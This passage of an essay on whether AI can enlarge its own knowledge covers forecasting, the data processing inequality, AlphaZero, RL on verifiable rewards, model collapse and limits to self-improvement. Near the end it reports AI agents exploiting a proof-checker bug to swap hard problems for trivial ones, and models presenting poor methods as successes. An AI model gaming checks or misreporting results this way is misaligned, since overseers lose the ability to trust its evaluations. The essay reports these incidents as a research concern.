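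Even if discovering what works takes an agent in the world, rather than a system that only writes about spears, that agent needn't be alive. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to connect transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm tried random changes on real hardware and kept the best ones. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and picked up radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating its own signal. The researchers had never defined "aerial" as a possible use of the tracks.

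But they had chosen the goal and built the equipment. The rest of the argument is more about motives than algorithms. A machine with no needs of its own may never look for a use that nobody has asked for. That might limit its independence, but people could still give a superintelligence plenty of goals.

### Foresight or fast adaptation?

By Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence has to outperform people, and people don't reliably foresee unprecedented events either. A superintelligence could gain a large advantage by recovering from surprises sooner. Suppose two forecasters have a Brier score of 0.05 in normal times, and both jump to 0.5 when the rules change, which happens every 100 days. If one needs ten days to adjust and the other needs one, their averages are 0.095 and 0.0545. The faster forecaster's average error is over 40% lower, even though neither foresaw any of the changes.

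Machines already forecast faster than people. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while the start-up FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. After a coup or a bank failure, a company could use AI to revise a thousand forecasts before a human team finished one.

But faster reasoning doesn't speed up the arrival of evidence. Will Thomas, whose company builds a model for fantasy football, argues in Reuters' *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026) that machines are weakest at the start of a season, when there is little data on new players and managers. A new virus poses the same problem with more at stake, because its fatality rate remains uncertain until enough patients have recovered or died. If the first surprise is fatal, as it was for Russell's chicken, there is no time to adapt,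 and only foresight or a margin of safety would help.

Forecasters can also overreact to news. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted to imply that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, because the Fed had not signalled a stop, and they were right. An AI that followed the markets would have made the markets' mistake within minutes.

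## Can a reasoning system enlarge its own knowledge?

Forecasting bots add to their knowledge base whenever they search the news, but people gathered that news. A critic could accept this and still insist that a machine can't add knowledge by itself, and part of that claim has been proved as a theorem.

### The data processing inequality

Let X be a fact about the world, Y the data a system has about it, and Z anything the system calculates from Y alone. The data processing inequality is:

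I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease, and a test gives the right result 90% of the time. A doctor starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about each patient, and the test removes 0.53 bits. Reprocessing the result on a computer can't remove any more, however long it runs. Adding random numbers wouldn't help either, because they have nothing to do with the patient.

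A second, independent test would raise the total to 0.74 bits. This is consistent with the inequality because the new result comes from the patient, not from the old result. The inequality limits only systems that receive no new data from what they are reasoning about.

The inequality, like the measure by which deduction adds 0 bits, ignores the work of calculating. If only one key makes an intercepted message readable, the ciphertext already determines the message, so by this measure codebreakers add no information when they decipher it. The inequality is a serious obstacle for a machine that lacks information, but not for one that has the information in a form it can't yet use.

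### Self-play

In chess, the rules already determine the best move in every position, but nobody can calculate it. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how AlphaZero gets closer to it by repeating four steps:

1. A neural network takes a position and gives each move a probability, p. It also gives the position a value, v, which estimates the result of the game from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
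2. A search tries out many continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has rarely tried. How often it tries each move gives a second, usually better set of probabilities, π.
3. The program uses π to choose moves for both sides until the game ends, and the rules give the result, z.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.

The quantity that training reduces is

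(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

plus a small penalty for large parameters. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search finds that the first move loses the queen a few moves later, and changes the probabilities to 10%, 20% and 70%. The second term is then 1.90, and it would fall to 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched those of the search. After enough training, the network prefers the third move without any search. The next search starts from this better guess and can spend its time on harder questions.

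AlphaZero started from random play and overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the rest, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. During training it discovered the twelve most popular human openings. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, chess has about 10⁴⁷ possible positions. AlphaZero trained on about 1.2 billion in those four hours, so it can't have succeeded by memorising positions.

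A game's rules make this possible because they give the exact consequence of every move and the result of every game, with very little computation. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the player, so the games never become too easy. Few other activities have all these advantages. A program could negotiate treaties against itself a billion times, but it would need a model of how governments react, and it would learn to exploit any mistakes in that model.

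### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Language models can learn in a similar way from problems with checkable answers. A model attempts a problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common method then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from.

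Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started a dispute about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. They compared models before and after training by the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

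A model could produce this pattern by becoming more reliable on some problems and losing the ability to solve others. Suppose it solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Its average success on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only A.

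Yue and colleagues also checked that the original models weren't just guessing by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 school-level problems that the model rarely solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24. They concluded that reinforcement learning made models better at finding solutions they could already produce. Distillation, which trains a model on the worked solutions of a stronger one, did add new abilities.

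Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest counterexample in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They wrote puzzles about sorting robots in a programming language they had invented, so no model could have seen solutions in its training data. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because no attempt earned a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more training steps, after which its success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

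In further experiments on other programming problems, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of skills they had practised, but they did much worse when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled everything their small models learned. Pretraining covered arithmetic problems of two to ten steps. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved the models' success on a single attempt but not the share of problems they solved within 128 attempts. Training on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the models could only occasionally solve, raised that share on problems longer than any in pretraining. Reinforcement learning also carried a skill over to a new setting, such as from zoo animals to schools, when that setting had made up 1%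 of the pretraining data, but not when it had made up only 0.1%.

Later work gives further reason to doubt that a model has gained no new abilities just because it scores lower when allowed many attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, note that a model with a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem on each attempt is practically certain to solve it within 256. More training on that problem can't improve the 256-attempt score, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower the score on other problems. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 rounds of training raised single-attempt success from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model became able to solve some problems that had been out of reach, but it stopped being able to solve a larger number. When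 the researchers trained the model only on problems it had failed eight times out of eight, so that it could learn only from its mistakes, its 256-attempt score on difficult tests rose above the original model's.

Cai and colleagues used a few worked solutions from a stronger model to make such problems learnable, and then applied reinforcement learning. Success within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Reinforcement learning can therefore build on new knowledge, but here that knowledge came from the stronger model.

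The dispute continued in November 2026. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the original finding, reporting that training changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, try to reconcile the two sides. They trained an image classifier mostly on certain classes, then used reinforcement learning to train it on the rare ones. The share of images it could classify correctly within several attempts rose at first, then fell as it forgot the common classes. They think similar forgetting hides real gains in language models, especially in well-practised subjects such as mathematics.

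The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A language model gives every text some probability, so with enough attempts it could produce any proof by chance, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. A program that chose chess moves at random could also play like a champion by luck, but with 30 moves to choose from each time, it would make 40 particular moves in a row about once in 10⁵⁹ tries. In that sense AlphaZero only sharpened abilities that random play already had. For practical purposes, though, a rise from one success in 10⁵⁹ to one in two is a new ability. Sun and colleagues show that training that rewards partial success can achieve something similar in a language model. Their main example is one narrow family of puzzles, but they report the same sudden jump with other models and kinds of problem.

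### Self-generated text

A model can also write its own training text. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier ones and found that the text degenerated over the generations, a process they called model collapse.

Rare facts disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and each new model learns only from 1,000 sentences written by the one before. There is a 37% chance that the first sample doesn't mention the disease. Even if every model copies the frequencies in its sample perfectly, there is an 84% chance that the disease has vanished after ten generations. It can't come back, because no later model has any source for it. This follows from the data processing inequality, which implies that no generation can have more information about the original text than the one before.

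The collapse depended on each generation's text replacing most or all of the original. Later in 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, which prevented the collapse. They proved that, for a simple linear model, the error then stays within about 1.64 times its starting value, however many generations follow.

Keeping the original text prevents a decline, but improvement requires a filter. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly, and a filter keeps 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 69% of the remaining answers are right, and the next model can learn from them. A perfect filter would raise this to 100%, and one that chose at random would leave it at 20%. The improvement comes entirely from the filter, so it depends on what information or computation the filter adds. An answer key or a user's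 complaint contains information that the model didn't have. A proof assistant adds no new information, but it does calculations that the model couldn't reliably do itself.

In 2023 Avi Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model write solutions to mathematics and programming problems, kept the correct ones and trained the model on them. This worked better than training on human-written solutions, though on the programming problems it soon stopped helping. Developers now use related methods at very large scale. Genewein and colleagues report that later training stages, often based on artificial tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to use as much compute as general pretraining, or more. They cite an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade, but expect this to slow progress rather than stop it if developers can generate good data fast enough.

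### Experiments

A machine has to make new observations to learn facts that its data don't settle. No theorem limits how much it can learn this way, but experiments take time and money, and thinking faster shortens only the time spent planning them.

One reply is that machines can work in parallel. Genewein and colleagues compare the 18-fold increase in researchers that kept Moore's law going with the ease of copying software. A company could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking compute from other tasks, or within weeks by installing more chips. But they add that this argument applies only to the thinking, so thousands of copies sharing one telescope would still spend most of their time waiting to use it.

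Choosing better experiments helps more. Suppose one of 1,024 ingredients is poisoning a cell culture, and each test takes a month. Testing the ingredients one at a time would take about 512 months on average. Testing a mixture of half the remaining candidates each time would take ten months. A better planner could number the ingredients in binary and run ten tests at once, one for each digit, where each test mixes all the ingredients that have a 1 in that place. After one month, the planner could read the harmful ingredient's number from the results, because its digit is 1 for each culture that was poisoned and 0 for each that wasn't.

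However, no planner could shorten the month itself, and many questions don't allow such shortcuts. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years. Simulation can replace some experiments, but only where people already understand the rules well enough to write a reliable simulator or have enough data to train one.

### Limits on self-improvement

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses limits of this kind against the idea that a machine could rapidly make itself superintelligent. He treats prediction as Bayesian inference, in which the probability of a hypothesis H given data D is

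P(H | D) = P(D | H) · P(H) / P(D)

A machine that reasons by Bayes' rule can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately or faster, by starting from a better prior, P(H), or by getting better data. Accuracy can't improve once the calculation is perfect, and speed can't exceed what the hardware allows. The machine can't improve its prior by thinking, because the prior is whatever it believed before it learned anything. Only data have no such limit, but the machine has to interact with the world to collect more.

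Benthall also shows how sensitive an intelligence explosion is to increases in the difficulty of improvement. In this model, intelligence I grows at the rate (aI + b)/(cI + d), where the numerator is the effort put into improvement and the denominator is its difficulty. If difficulty is constant (c = 0), growth is exponential. If difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, the growth rate levels off at a/c and there is no explosion.

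Benthall identifies real limits but doesn't show that they are close to human ability. AlphaZero went from random to superhuman play with no outside data beyond the rules and no change in its design or hardware. It improved by calculating better, and the limit on that is evidently far above the best human players. Sotala makes the same point about prediction in general in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, arguing that the existence of limits doesn't imply that people are near them. Benthall doesn't consider his own argument decisive.

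*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a 2023 essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, argues that learning has a speed limit. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a superintelligence could come up with general relativity after seeing three webcam frames of a falling apple. According to the essay, three frames probably don't contain enough information, but its main objection is that a mind has to build each inference on earlier ones. Nobody can learn to exponentiate, for example, before learning to multiply. A system can skip steps only by reusing knowledge it already has, which also took time to build.

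In the comments, a reader replied that AlphaZero had rediscovered centuries of chess theory in an afternoon. The essayist answered a similar point by saying that such programs need a huge number of games. Both are right. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 chips, so four hours of training took 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. The games could run in parallel, but the 300,000 updates to the network had to run in sequence, which they did at about 20 a second. Learning does take many sequential steps, but a computer can take them so fast that this does little to keep humans ahead.

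### Where feedback is weak

Fast steps are useful only with feedback on whether they go in the right direction. Sotala cites a 1992 comparison by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions in which experience does and doesn't produce good judgement. Chess masters, mathematicians and weather forecasters were among those who performed well, while stock brokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists were among those who performed badly. Shanteau attributed much of the difference to feedback. A weather forecaster faces the same kind of task every day and soon finds out whether the forecast was right. AI has also made some of its most striking progress in chess, mathematics and weather forecasting, probably for the same reason.

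Judging research proposals is a task with slow and ambiguous feedback. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would do at least as well as that model about 4% of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, they scored around chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Experts often disagree too, and 92 pairs is a small sample, but greater ability in mathematics had not brought better judgement on this test.

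The same weakness could explain why the models in Epoch AI's invention experiment presented poor methods as successes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Such a gap can grow even while AI improves at both, but it means that a record of solved theorems is a poor guide to how well a machine would choose a research programme or run a hospital.

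Even a strict check can fail when a system has an incentive to bypass it. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents quickly adopted the trick, although some objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Genewein and colleagues doubt that such incidents are isolated, and consider reliable evaluation of superhuman systems an unsolved problem. Without reliable evaluation, a machine that trains on its own successes may get better only at satisfying a faulty test.

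AI research has both kinds of task. A program can time a piece of code, but judging which line of research deserves a year's work is much harder. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November and based partly on the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

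This is the best evidence so far that AI can speed up its own improvement outside a game. But the system that improved included Anthropic's researchers and computers as well as its models, and the estimate doesn't cover open-ended tasks. Outsiders also can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate.
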